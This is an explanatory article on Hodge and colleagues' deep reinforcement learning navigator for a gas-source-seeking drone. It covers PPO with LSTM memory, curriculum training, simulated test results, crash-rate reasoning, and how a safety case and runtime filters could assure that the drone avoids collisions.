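# Victoria Hodge on deep reinforcement learning for drone navigation and its safety assurance

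## The leak-finding drone and how its navigator works

Small drones can carry gas detectors, thermal cameras and other sensors into places that people cannot reach or safely enter. One use for them is to find the source of a problem such as a gas leak, a chemical spill or a forest fire. In *Deep reinforcement learning for drone navigation using sensor data*, Hodge, Hawkins and Alexander (2020) trained a neural network to guide a drone to such a source without a map of the area. They used reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. They did all the training and testing in simulation, then asked what evidence would justify trusting the network not to plan a collision on a real flight.

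All three work in computer science at York. The university lists Hodge's fields as AI, machine learning, anomaly detection and the safety of robots. Her co-authors specialise in safety, Hawkins in safety cases and Alexander in the analysis and testing of autonomous robots. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave safely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while its stated context holds. For example, a safety case for flights in an empty warehouse does not cover flights down a mine.

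### A recommender, a pilot and an override

Eight sensor plates clip together into an octagon under the drone, each facing outwards in a different direction. Software compares their readings with the normal background to detect anomalies, which are readings that deviate markedly from the rest, such as a gas concentration well above its usual level. The software first determines whether there is an anomaly, then which plate has the most anomalous reading. If it is the north-east plate, the drone should head north-east.

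Hodge and colleagues took the sensor module and the detector as given, and worked on turning a rough bearing into a series of moves around obstacles. Their navigation recommender does this. They compare it to the satnav in a car: it displays a direction of travel, and a human pilot or an autopilot does the flying. The drone's own collision-avoidance system overrides the recommendation if following it would take the drone into an obstacle, such as a concrete pillar. How far that override can be relied on is a question for the safety argument. Once the drone reaches the source, it transmits the coordinates so that people in breathing apparatus, who often have only about 20 minutes of air, can go straight to the spot.

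A*, a long-established search algorithm, is the obvious tool for finding a path, but it is poorly suited to a drone that discovers walls only when it reaches them. A* extends many candidate paths from the starting point, always working on the most promising one and going back to an earlier one when the current path turns out worse. Going back takes a computer almost no time when it has a complete map, but the drone would have to fly every abandoned path out and back. A* also has to restart its calculation if the layout changes or the wind pushes the drone off course. The authors therefore wanted a method that decides one step at a time from local information.

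Besides RL, Hodge and her co-authors considered genetic algorithms and swarm methods, which can get stuck on a mediocre solution, and fuzzy logic, which is slow to recompute a path when the surroundings change. Ordinary supervised learning would have required a large set of example situations with a quality score for each path, and producing those labels accurately takes a great deal of work. RL needs no labels, only a simulator and a rule for scoring what happens.

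### What goes into the network, and what earns reward

The simulated world is a two-dimensional square grid, randomly generated in the Unity game engine. Each cell is empty, holds an obstacle or holds the goal, and nothing moves except the drone. In RL terms, the drone is the *agent*, and its four *actions* are moving one cell north, east, south or west.

The *state* is the full situation, meaning the position of every obstacle, the goal and the drone. The agent receives only an *observation*, the part of the state that a real drone could plausibly sense. Unity's *ML-Agents Theory*, the guide to the toolkit used in the paper, warns that people often confuse the two, and the paper does use "state" for what is strictly an observation. Because the agent observes only part of the state, the problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens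 next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This is true of the grid but not of the drone's narrow view of it, which causes trouble later.

After each move the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. A *policy* is the learned rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. Here it assigns a probability to each of the four moves. The agent is trained to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of each reward by one per cent for every step of delay.

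The observation consists of six numbers. Four describe the contents of the cells immediately to the north, east, south and west. The other two describe where the goal lies:

d(x) = dist_x / max(dist_x, dist_y)

d(y) = dist_y / max(dist_x, dist_y)

Take a goal 10 cells east and 5 cells north. The larger distance is 10, so the pair is (1, 0.5). A goal 20 cells east and 10 north gives (1, 0.5) as well. The network receives the direction of the goal and learns nothing about its range. (The printed formula carries no signs. Without them the network could not tell east from west, so the distances on top are presumably signed, with the larger of the two magnitudes underneath.)

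Discarding the range lets one network work on a grid of any size. Some earlier treatments of grid navigation fed the whole grid to the network as a picture, one pixel per cell. That requires a complete map and fixes the grid's size. A 16×16 grid needs 256 inputs and a 32×32 grid needs 1,024, so a network built for the first cannot accept the second. The drone's network takes six numbers on any grid. Hodge and her co-authors tried several ways of scaling the distances, and the one that discards the range gave the best results.

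A real ring of eight sensors would give a coarser direction than the simulation does. A source 10 cells east and 5 north lies about 27 degrees north of due east, closer to the north-east plate than to the east one. A rule that follows the plate with the strongest reading would turn (1, 0.5) into (1, 1).

The four obstacle inputs give the network the contents of every cell the drone could enter on its next move. Obstacles in the simulator stand still, and a command to go north always moves the drone exactly one cell north, so the network always has enough information to avoid a collision on the next move. When a trained navigator does crash in the simulator, the cause is therefore a flaw in what it learned rather than missing sensor information.

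The rewards are simple. Reaching the goal earns +1 and hitting an obstacle earns −1. Each step also costs a little, to discourage wandering:

step penalty = −1 / longestPath, where longestPath = (n − 1)n/2 + n on an n×n grid

The second expression simplifies to n(n + 1)/2, which is a little over half the cells in the grid, or about the length of a corridor that snakes through every other row. On a 16×16 grid it equals 136, so the penalty per step is roughly 0.007. The goal 10 cells east and 5 north is at least 15 moves away. A drone that flies there directly loses about 0.11 to penalties and finishes with about 0.89, while one that takes 40 moves finishes with about 0.71.

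This scheme penalises collisions but does not forbid them. On the 16×16 grid, a crash carries the same penalty as 136 wasted steps. Without discounting, a hopelessly lost drone could reduce its total penalty by crashing. The discount factor prevents this. Each later penalty counts for one per cent less than the one before, so wandering forever on that grid adds up to a penalty of 100/136, or about 0.74, which is still less than the penalty of 1 for crashing at once. On larger grids the step penalty is smaller, so the margin is wider.

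### How PPO improves the policy

Training starts with arbitrary network weights, so the initial policy is bad. Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms used here, fly the drone with the current policy, record what happens, and adjust the weights to make moves that turned out well more probable and moves that turned out badly less probable. They judge a move by its *advantage*, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's expected average from that position. If the drone could expect a total reward of 0.6 from some cell, and going east led to 0.8, the advantage of going east was 0.2.

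The difficulty is how far to adjust. A batch of recorded flights describes how things go under the policy that flew them. Squeeze the batch too hard and the new policy ends up somewhere the data tell you little about, often somewhere much worse. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, dealt with this by putting a hard limit on how much the policy could change, at the price of some complicated mathematics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to much the same end. Their algorithm, PPO, leaves the size of the change unconstrained and removes the profit from making it large. It maximises this quantity:

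L(θ) = E[ min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the set of network weights that training adjusts.
- E is the average over the recorded steps in the batch.
- *ratio* is the probability that the new policy gives to the recorded move, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. It equals 1 before any change.
- A is the estimated advantage of that move.
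- ε is a small number that sets the range of the clip. Hodge and colleagues used 0.2.
- clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is the ratio itself while it stays between 0.8 and 1.2, and the nearer of those two limits once it goes outside.

Suppose the old policy went east from one cell 40% of the time, going east had an advantage of 1, and an update raises the probability to 60%. The ratio is then 1.5. The first term inside the min is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the second is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2, so this step contributes the smaller value, 1.2. The contribution already reaches 1.2 at a probability of 48%, so raising the probability further gains nothing, and this step no longer changes the weights.

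Because the rule takes the smaller of the two terms, clipping ignores a change in probability only when the change would increase the objective. Suppose instead that going east had an advantage of −1, and the update still raised its probability by half. The two terms are now −1.5 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.5, so the increase in the bad move's probability counts in full and training still pushes to reverse it.

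Clipping does not strictly limit how much the policy can change. All the recorded steps share one set of weights, so adjustments made for one situation shift the probabilities in others. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a teaching guide to the algorithm, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and OpenAI's code includes a check that stops an update once the average divergence passes a threshold. Clipping still provides most of the restraint. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the algorithm on seven simulated robot-control tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With no clipping or other restraint, it was −0.39, lowered by one task on which training left the robot far worse than random. Those tasks involved continuous control of jointed bodies, which is very different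 from moving around a grid, so the results are evidence for the algorithm in general and not for the drone.

After each update, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one with the new policy, which makes it an *on-policy* algorithm. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes its model as "off-policy". OpenAI's guide lists PPO as on-policy, and Unity's documentation contrasts it with soft actor-critic, another algorithm in the toolkit, which can learn from experience collected at any time in the past. On-policy training data depend on how the policy was flying when they were collected, so a policy that stops entering dead ends also stops collecting experience of them.

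A second error appears where the paper introduces the formula and describes ε as "an entropy factor to boost exploration". Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a high-entropy policy explores more, but ε does not control entropy. Schulman and colleagues encourage exploration through a separate entropy bonus with its own coefficient. The paper's appendix correctly defines ε, set to 0.2, as the acceptable divergence between old and new policies, and β, set to 0.0025, as the strength of the entropy term. A reader who followed the main text and raised ε to get more exploration would instead get larger and less stable updates. The results are probably unaffected, since they come from the toolkit's own PPO code and the appendix settings.

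### Why the navigator needs a memory

A drone might fly into a corridor one cell wide, several cells deep and closed at its eastern end because the goal lies due east beyond it. At the far end there are walls to the north, east and south, so the drone backs out one cell to the west. Its inputs now show walls to the north and south, free cells to the east and west, and a goal direction of (1, 0). It received the same six numbers on the way in, when it flew east. A policy without memory must respond to the same numbers with the same probabilities, so the drone most likely goes east again.

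Hodge and colleagues saw this in their first navigator, which stepped back and forth in dead ends or circled. A policy that works with probabilities may occasionally pick the unlikely move, but it would have to do so several times in a row to escape a deep corridor. The problem arises because, as noted earlier, the navigator receives six numbers instead of the full state of the grid, which would make history unnecessary.

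Their solution was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network layer that carries information forward from earlier steps. It keeps a set of numbers, its hidden state, and updates them at each step. Gates, whose settings the network also learns, control what the layer stores, deletes and passes on. In the corridor, the six inputs are the same on the way in and on the way out, but the hidden state differs because the drone has reached the end wall before it heads out. The policy can therefore learn to go east on the way in and to keep going west on the way out.

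The authors built two navigators with memory, PPO8 and PPO16, named for their LSTM lengths of 8 and 16 steps. They describe PPO8 as remembering the last eight steps taken. Unity's *Training Configuration File* instead defines this setting as the length of the experience sequences used in training, and a separate setting controls how much the hidden state can hold. By that definition, PPO8 learned to use its memory from eight-step stretches of flight, but it may remember further back than eight steps. Under either definition, sequences that are too short give the network little chance to learn how to escape a deep dead end, and longer ones slow the training.

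The network is small, with or without memory. It takes six numbers as input and outputs one of four moves. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the LSTM adds a recurrent connection between them. Without the LSTM, fully connected layers of this size have about 4,900 adjustable weights.

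## Training and testing in simulation

### A flat world of fixed obstacles

Hodge and colleagues split the simulation between two programs. Unity generates the grid, moves the drone and adds up the reward. A Python program runs the neural network. At each step it receives the six inputs from Unity and sends back a move, and during training it also adjusts the network's weights. The researchers froze the weights for the tests so that a navigator could not keep learning from the test grids.

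Hodge and her colleagues choose the size of the grid and the number of obstacles, and a random number generator places the obstacles. The grid is flat, so the drone cannot fly over them. Two adjacent obstacles form a short wall, and a larger cluster can form a pocket with only one way in. Adding obstacles makes a grid harder mainly because more of them join up. The paper describes no check that a route to the goal exists. When obstacles fill a quarter of the cells, a goal away from the edge has about a 1 in 256 chance of being blocked on all four sides, which is roughly eight grids in 2,000.

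Hodge and her co-authors started in simulation because real-world testing is expensive and hard to organise, and because they wanted to know the system's merits and limits before attempting real flights. In *NavRL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) point to another reason, which applies to RL in general. The agent learns from its own collisions, so early training has to happen somewhere that collisions do no damage.

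This simulator gives the network the direction of the source without modelling the gas, whereas a real drone would have to work out the direction from its sensors. In *Information-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Gas Source Localization using sUAS* (2026), Giri, Zhao and colleagues simulated the gas as well, as puffs carried by wind flowing around obstacles in three dimensions. They note that in turbulent air, the direction in which the concentration rises is mostly downwind, away from the leak. Their navigator, which combines RL with a conventional planner, found moving sources in nearly 80% of simulated trials, compared with about 30% for classical methods.

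### Lessons of increasing difficulty

Hodge and her co-authors found that training on one kind of grid did not produce a good all-round navigator. When trained with a single obstacle per grid, the drone learned to fly straight to the goal but later struggled wherever two or more obstacles joined. When trained with 32 obstacles from the start, it learned to wander, which helped it get around walls but wasted steps on nearly empty grids.

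Their solution was curriculum learning, or training on easy tasks before harder ones. The lessons used 16×16 grids with 1, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 obstacles, and each lesson started with the network weights from the previous one. The drone therefore learned to head straight for the goal before it learned to make detours. They report that after the final lesson, the drone still flew efficiently on grids with one obstacle.

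Ordinary curriculum learning fixes the length of each lesson in advance, which is hard to get right. Hodge and her colleagues use *incremental curriculum learning*, which lets a person change the length during training. In their example, they plan 5 million iterations for the first lesson and track the mean final reward over blocks of 10,000 iterations. If the reward is still rising at the end, they add 500,000 iterations and check again. If it settles early, they can end the lesson early. They also tried using the network's loss and its entropy to decide when to end a lesson, but those measures made the lessons too long or too short, and the resulting navigators coped less well with new grids.

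Adding memory slowed learning in the first lesson. PPO without memory took 50,000 iterations to reach a mean reward of 0.9, PPO8 took 150,000 and PPO16 took 240,000. On a 16×16 grid, a drone earns 0.9 by reaching the goal in about 14 moves, so all three were flying well within the first twentieth of the lesson. The remaining iterations served to make them consistent. PPO8's reward dropped at around 1 million iterations and then recovered, and after 3 million it was the steadiest of the three. At 5 million, Hodge and her colleagues judged PPO8 ready for the second lesson and thought the other two needed at least 500,000 more iterations. PPO8 settled quickly in the second lesson because it had already learned to reach a goal.

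Mean reward is a reasonable measure of how efficiently a navigator flies, but a poor measure of how safely it flies. A flight that crashes instead of succeeding earns about 2 less reward, so one crash in 1,000 flights lowers the mean by only 0.002. Nobody would notice that drop on these curves, which also rise and fall because some blocks contain longer routes than others.

The paper gives no test results for navigators trained without the curriculum, so the evidence for the method is limited to what the researchers observed. Xu and colleagues measured how much a curriculum helped. They used PPO to train simulated drones among 350 fixed obstacles and some moving ones, adding 20 more moving obstacles each time the success rate passed 80%. With 100 moving obstacles, the best success rate was 80.96% with the curriculum and 62.30% without it, for the same total training time. Their task was harder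 than the York one, but the result also supports using a curriculum.

### Four navigators on eight kinds of grid

The tests compared the three trained networks with a simple hand-written rule called the heuristic. It makes whichever move brings the drone closest to the goal. If an obstacle blocks that move, it picks at random from the moves that are free. The heuristic uses no learning or memory, so the comparison shows how much the training helped.

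Each navigator flew 2,000 random grids in each of eight settings: 32×32 grids with 32, 64, 128 or 256 obstacles, and 64×64 grids with 64, 128, 256 or 512. A flight ended when the drone reached the goal, hit an obstacle or used up 1,000 steps. The researchers looked through 50 to 100 layouts from each set to check that the obstacles were well spread and formed a good mix of shapes. The table shows how many flights reached the goal in four of the settings.

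| Grid | Obstacles | Share of cells filled | Heuristic | PPO | PPO8 | PPO16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 32 | 3% | 1,986 | 1,993 | 1,994 | 1,985 |
| 32×32 | 256 | 25% | 1,100 | 1,346 | 1,739 | 1,866 |
| 64×64 | 64 | 1.6% | 1,997 | 1,994 | 1,992 | 1,944 |
| 64×64 | 512 | 12.5% | 1,504 | 1,857 | 1,858 | 1,755 |

Memory helps most on the crowded 32×32 grid, where obstacles often join into dead ends. PPO16 failed there 134 times, PPO8 261 times, PPO without memory 654 times and the heuristic 900 times. The heuristic's random moves can carry it along a flat wall to its end, but not out of a long, narrow corridor that is closed at the end nearest the goal. There it moves back and forth until it runs out of steps, much as PPO without memory does.

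The nearly empty 64×64 grid has few dead ends to escape, and the heuristic failed least often there, with three failures. PPO had six and PPO8 had eight, and differences that small could easily be chance. PPO16 had 56, too many to be chance. Hodge and colleagues saw both navigators with memory, PPO8 and PPO16, drift away from straight lines. They suggest that a longer memory gives the network more possible behaviours to explore during training.

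Failures also increased more on larger grids for the navigators with memory. Obstacles fill an eighth of the cells on both the 32×32 grid with 128 obstacles and the 64×64 grid with 512, but routes on the larger grid are about twice as long, so failures could be expected to roughly double. PPO without memory was close to this, going from 70 failures to 143, but PPO8 went from 39 to 142 and PPO16 from 56 to 245. The pattern is the same in the other two pairs of settings with matching density. Perhaps the navigators with memory had learned to use it on short flights and used it less well on long ones.

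Hodge and her colleagues recommend PPO8 for general use, PPO16 for very crowded places and the heuristic for open ones. The results broadly support these recommendations, but the paper reports only one set of results for each navigator and does not show how much a second training run would have changed them.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the training, so it is unclear how new the test grids were to the agents. The description of the curriculum puts every lesson on a 16×16 grid, which matches the training curves for the first two lessons. The test section states that the agents trained only on 32×32 grids with 32 obstacles, and that every other setting was new to them. If the first account is right, training ended with obstacles in one cell out of eight, and only one of the eight test settings was more crowded. If the second is right, obstacles never filled more than one cell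 in 32 during training, and five of the eight test settings were more crowded, which would make the results on crowded grids more impressive. The individual layouts were almost certainly new either way, because so many are possible.

### Crashes and time-outs

Hodge and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the number of successful flights, so a drone that hits an obstacle and one that runs out of steps both count as failures. The difference matters for safety because a crash is the accident that the navigator must not cause, while a time-out is only an unsuccessful search. They don't publish separate counts, but they remark that the navigators with memory tend to crash and rarely get stuck, while PPO without memory and the heuristic often get stuck and crash less. The heuristic, as they describe it, never enters a cell that contains an obstacle, so all of its failures should be time-outs.

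The published averages are enough to work out a minimum number of crashes for PPO8 on the crowded 32×32 grid. The paper contains no such calculation, so this one is this reference's own. It needs three facts about the rewards:

- A successful flight earns at most 1.
- A crash costs at least 1, plus the penalties for the steps before it.
- A time-out costs 1,000 step penalties of 1/528 each, or about 1.89.

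PPO8 succeeded 1,739 times, failed 261 times and had a mean reward of 0.65. Allowing for rounding, the mean was at least 0.645, which makes a total of at least 1,290 over 2,000 flights. If T of the failures were time-outs and the rest were crashes, then:

1739 − (261 − T) − 1.894T ≥ 1290

This simplifies to 0.894T ≤ 188, so T is at most 210. At least 51 of the 261 failures were therefore crashes, or about one flight in 40. The real number is probably much higher, because the calculation assumes that successful flights incurred no step penalties. If they took 30 steps on average, the minimum rises to about 160 crashes. The same method gives no minimum for PPO16, so its failures could all have been time-outs, given the published figures.

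The heuristic's published mean reward in this setting, −1.04, fits the reward formula badly. If its 900 failures were all time-outs with a penalty of 1.89 each, its 1,100 successful flights must have taken about 700 steps on average, which is surprisingly slow when the limit is 1,000. The penalty for a time-out may have been larger in the tests than the formula implies. If so, PPO8 must have crashed more often than calculated, since fewer time-outs would fit its average.

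Mean reward is also a misleading score for comparing navigators. On a 32×32 grid, a crash in the first 470 or so steps is penalised less than a time-out, so a navigator could raise its average by crashing early instead of getting stuck. On a 64×64 grid, a crash is always worse because the step penalty is smaller and a time-out lowers the reward by only 1000/2080, or about 0.48.

Training penalised even endless wandering less than an immediate crash, because the discount factor shrinks later penalties. The reported averages count every step penalty in full, so they do not show that training encouraged the drone to crash. Adding memory does not always increase collisions. Haddad and Khudher (2026), in *Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for UAV Navigation Using PPO-LSTM*, added an LSTM to a simulated drone with a laser scanner. Its success rate rose from 64.5% to 83.9%, and collisions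 fell by more than 70%.

Since the York drone always senses an obstacle before moving into it, a simple check that rejects such moves would have prevented every crash in the simulator. Such a check is harder to build for a real aircraft, which has momentum and imperfect sensors. Xu and colleagues added a check that changes the drone's velocity when it would lead to a collision. In 20 simulated runs among moving obstacles, it reduced average collisions per run from 2.70 to 0.85.

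Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, count each type of failure separately for a navigator that also uses PPO, an LSTM and a curriculum. In 1,000 simulated runs with a top speed of 3 metres per second, it had 989 successes, 10 crashes and one time-out. At 6 metres per second, it had 878 successes, 110 crashes, one time-out and 11 exits from the permitted area. A single success rate would not show that almost all the failures were crashes. They also report that the drone still has trouble backing out of dead ends, and suggest that it needs a stronger memory.

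### From simulation to real flight

Hodge and colleagues planned to try real sensor data and a more realistic simulator before asking a human pilot to fly with the navigator's advice. Other groups have since flown real drones with navigators trained in simulation. In *Chasing Ghosts* (France, Daescu and colleagues, 2026), a small drone searched a 200-square-metre indoor course for a source of ethanol vapour and found it in every trial, with five trials per method. With the same type of sensor, the RL navigator took 104 seconds on average and a hand-written rule took 98, so here too a simple rule did as well as a trained navigator. Dutta and colleagues flew a drone about ten times as heavy as the simulated one around pillars outdoors, and all 24 trials succeeded. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a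 drone reached 7.5 metres per second in forests, with a safety filter correcting the network's commands. Other real flights included collisions. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a drone reached all 12 of its goals but had a collision on the way to one of them. In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone crossed three obstacle courses untouched in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. These results show that skills learned in simulation can carry over to real aircraft, but there were far too few flights to establish a low crash rate. A drone that failed one flight in ten would still have about an 8% chance of completing 24 in a row.

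## From hazard analysis to a safety argument

A crash that reduces the navigator's reward in the simulator could hurt someone on a real flight, so Hodge and colleagues finish their paper with a safety analysis. They analyse only collisions, though they recognise that the system could also do harm indirectly, for example if a failed search delays a rescue.

### What could go wrong with each function

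Functional failure analysis (FFA) takes each function of a system and asks what happens if it fails. Hodge and her co-authors take the method from a York thesis. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, gives three guidewords to prompt the analyst:

- function not provided
- function provided when not required
- function provided incorrectly

For each failure, the analyst works out the effects and records any change that the design needs. In Pumfrey's example, a car's speed sensor stops sending data. Losing the data has little effect on the engine controller, because the engine uses the speed mainly for cross-checks. In the automatic gearbox, it makes gear changes late and inaccurate, so Pumfrey calls for a warning to the driver. An analyst can identify these effects before anyone builds the car, because the method needs only a description of what each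 part is for.

Hodge and colleagues publish the part of their analysis that concerns collisions. They rate all four failures in it as potentially catastrophic.

| Function | Guideword | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Determine which way to move | Provided incorrectly | The system plans a collision |
| Move | Provided when not required | The drone makes an unplanned move |
| Move | Provided incorrectly | The drone's move does not match the plan |
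| Avoid collision | Not provided | Nothing stops a collision |

The navigation recommender only determines which way to move, so the analysis gives it a single safety requirement, that it "shall never plan a move that leads to collision with an obstacle".

Engineers could work that out without a formal method, and the authors call the results "elementary and perhaps quite predictable". They include the analysis to illustrate the technique. On a more complicated system, FFA can find hazards that engineers would miss using judgement alone. Its structure also gives the writers of a safety case grounds to argue that they have found every hazardous failure, and outside experts can check the documented analysis.

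That argument depends on a complete list of functions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Functional Safety Analysis*, the analysis may miss hazards if the description leaves out less obvious functions, and analysts have to identify carefully how functions depend on each other. The York table has no entry for sensing obstacles, although a failure there could cause a collision. It also covers only the absence of collision avoidance, but avoidance can go wrong in other ways. Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, point out that a drone moving sideways to dodge one obstacle can drift towards others outside its field of view. The table should therefore have a separate row for "Avoid collision, provided incorrectly".

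### Evidence about the training, the model and the drone

Hodge and her colleagues want evidence about the training, the learned model and the performance of the whole drone before anyone relies on the recommender.

They ask whether the simulated training cases are sufficient for robust performance in the real world, and whether the training deals well with rare situations that have serious consequences. The number of runs does not answer either question because, as they point out, 1,000 runs through nearly identical scenes are worth less than one run through a new kind of scene. The simulation must also resemble reality closely enough for the learned behaviour to carry over.

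For the learned model, Hodge and her colleagues ask whether the test cases differ enough from the training cases and represent real situations. A navigator that has memorised its training grids could pass a test on similar grids and fail elsewhere.

Evidence about the whole drone has to come from real flights. These would show whether the recommender still meets its requirement when it works with real sensors, motors and flight software, and whether the simulation's assumptions hold.

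Hodge and her co-authors write that engineers generally consider system tests, such as flights of the real aircraft, insufficient on their own for safety-related systems, and that they also test the parts, as programmers test individual units of software. The drone's override is a specific reason to test the recommender separately. If the recommender sends the drone towards a pillar and the override stops it, the flight ends safely and counts as a pass, although the recommender has broken its only safety requirement. Unless the testers log every recommendation, they won't learn about the fault until the override fails too.

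Testing the learned model has a similar weakness, because any set of tests covers only some of the situations the drone could meet. Knowing how the network was trained helps the assessor judge whether good test results are likely to extend to untested situations.

### What the simulator assumes

Hodge and colleagues list the simplifications in their simulation and discuss what each could mean in flight. Two of them bear directly on collisions.

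**The simulator never gives the network a wrong reading.** A real sensor may miss an obstacle, and the network would then treat the cell as free. Hodge and her colleagues plan to add occasional errors to the simulated readings so that the navigator can learn to cope with them. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) measured the effect of bad data on a different task. They simulated about 65 delivery drones that used a policy trained with PPO to keep at least 100 metres apart. Violations rose from 0.02 per run with accurate satellite positioning to 0.67 with the worst errors they tested, which were chosen to hide danger.

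Every simulated move happens exactly as commanded, but wind could push a real drone sideways into a wall even though the recommended cell was free. This failure would fall under "move inconsistent with plan" in the FFA. Hodge and her colleagues suggest adding wind to the simulation if wind matters where the drone will fly. The simulated drone also has no momentum, so it never needs room to stop.

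The simulation applies the same penalty for hitting any obstacle. In a real building, some collisions would be much worse than others, so Hodge and her co-authors suggest varying the penalty. This would help a navigator that has to choose between risks, but the safety requirement still forbids every collision.

The remaining assumptions mostly affect the search. One is that there is only one anomaly. Two gas leaks could make the drone swing back and forth as the strongest reading switched between them. Poor ventilation could let gas collect far from the leak and draw the drone to the wrong place. Even near the right place, the drone might have to circle and compare readings to find the exact source. The authors also accept that the navigator could get trapped in a complicated dead end. The drone would then retrace its flight path to base, or land and wait for rescue if a collapse had made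 the way back unsafe.

### Does the evidence support "never"?

The paper states that the training was done so that the safety requirement "is met", but its test results contradict this. The published averages imply that PPO8 crashed at least 51 times in 2,000 flights on the most crowded 32×32 grid, even with perfect sensors and exact movement. The training penalised collisions, which is evidence that the designers considered the requirement, but the finished navigator does not satisfy it.

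Even 2,000 flights without a crash would not have proved that the drone would never crash. If the chance of a crash is p per flight, the chance of 2,000 flights without one is (1 − p)^2000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0015. The researchers could therefore have said with 95% confidence only that the crash rate was below about 0.15%, or one flight in 670.

Doubling the number of flights halves the limit. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million flights without a crash. A fast simulator can run that many, but a real drone making ten-minute flights would need about 57 years in the air. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that measuring the reliability of such software statistically would take an infeasible amount of testing. Extra simulated flights are easy to run, but they give the crash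 rate on random grids, which may differ from the rate in a real building.

Hodge and her co-authors put the number of ways to place 32 obstacles on a 16×16 grid at about 5 × 10^40. They could not test them all, so they rely on a random number generator to provide good coverage. Random placement avoids favouring any particular layout, but buildings are not random and are full of features such as corridors. On a 32×32 grid with 128 obstacles, a straight dead end one cell wide and four cells deep, away from the edges, should appear in fewer than one layout in 50,000, so a test of 2,000 such grids would probably not include one. To cover rare but important cases, someone has to think of them and build them deliberately.

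The requirement can be checked without testing the huge number of layouts, because it concerns the next move, and PPO without memory chooses that move from six numbers. On a 32×32 grid, the goal can be in 3,968 positions relative to the drone, and there are 15 ways for at least one of the four neighbouring cells to contain an obstacle. That makes about 60,000 combinations, many of which give the network the same inputs because it does not receive the distance to the goal. A computer could check every combination in seconds and list any in which the network favours a blocked cell. This would be much stronger evidence than 2,000 random flights.

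It would not work for the recommended navigator, PPO8, because its choices also depend on a memory that can hold too many different values to list. Networks like these also normally give every move a probability above zero, so a policy that picks moves at random according to those probabilities would occasionally fly into a wall, even if it were very well trained. Always taking the most probable move would remove that particular risk.

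### When the recommender and the override share a sensor

The paper calls the drone's collision-avoidance system "a separate safety net", but the recommender gets its obstacle data from that system. If the system fails to detect a pillar, the recommender may advise flying into it, and the system will not override that advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommender makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, and the override also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in a million encounters. But if the sensor they share misses one obstacle in 1,000, both fail together about once in 1,000 encounters, and improving the network would not prevent those failures.

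Butler and Finelli question a similar assumption in software, that separately written versions of a program won't fail at the same time. The override can still stop the drone when the network makes a mistake despite correct sensor data. A human pilot who can see the pillar might also prevent the collision. But to claim two independent protections, a safety case would need a second way of detecting obstacles, or evidence that the shared one almost never misses any.

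The authors describe their analysis as a strategy, leave the complete safety case for the drone outside the paper's scope, and acknowledge that testing only in a simulator limits the assurance they can provide. Their conclusion nevertheless says they "demonstrated" assurance of the training, the model and the drone. The analysis does not support that, especially for the drone, which they never flew.

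### Enforcing the rule in flight

Another approach is to let the network choose and have ordinary software block any dangerous choice. This would be easy on the York grid. Suppose the policy gives north a probability of 10%, east 60%, south 20% and west 10%, and there is an obstacle to the north. The software sets north to zero and divides the others by 0.9 so that they add up to 100% again, which raises east to about 67%. If all four cells are blocked, the drone hovers.

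Every navigator in the simulator would then meet the requirement, however badly it had been trained. Hodge and her colleagues already use this rule in their hand-written heuristic, but they do not apply it to the networks. Doing so would also simplify the safety argument, which could rest on the obstacle data and a few lines of code instead of the behaviour of a neural network.

A real drone cannot stop instantly, so the software has to act before the obstacle is in the next cell. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, explains a common method. It starts with a number that is positive while the drone is far enough away:

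h = r² − d²

Here r is the distance from the drone to the centre of the obstacle, and d is the smallest distance allowed. The filter permits only accelerations that satisfy

h″ + (α₁ + α₂)h′ + α₁α₂h ≥ 0

where h′ is how fast h is changing, h″ is how fast h′ is changing, and α₁ and α₂ are positive settings that determine how early the drone must react. If the requested acceleration breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest one that obeys it.

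Suppose the drone is 3 metres from the centre of an obstacle, must stay 1 metre away, and is flying straight at it at 1 metre per second. With both settings at 1, h is 8 and h′ is −6. If the drone brakes at a metres per second squared, h″ is 2 + 6a. The rule becomes 2 + 6a − 12 + 8 ≥ 0, so a must be at least one third. If the policy's command would keep the speed constant, the filter brakes at that minimum rate instead.

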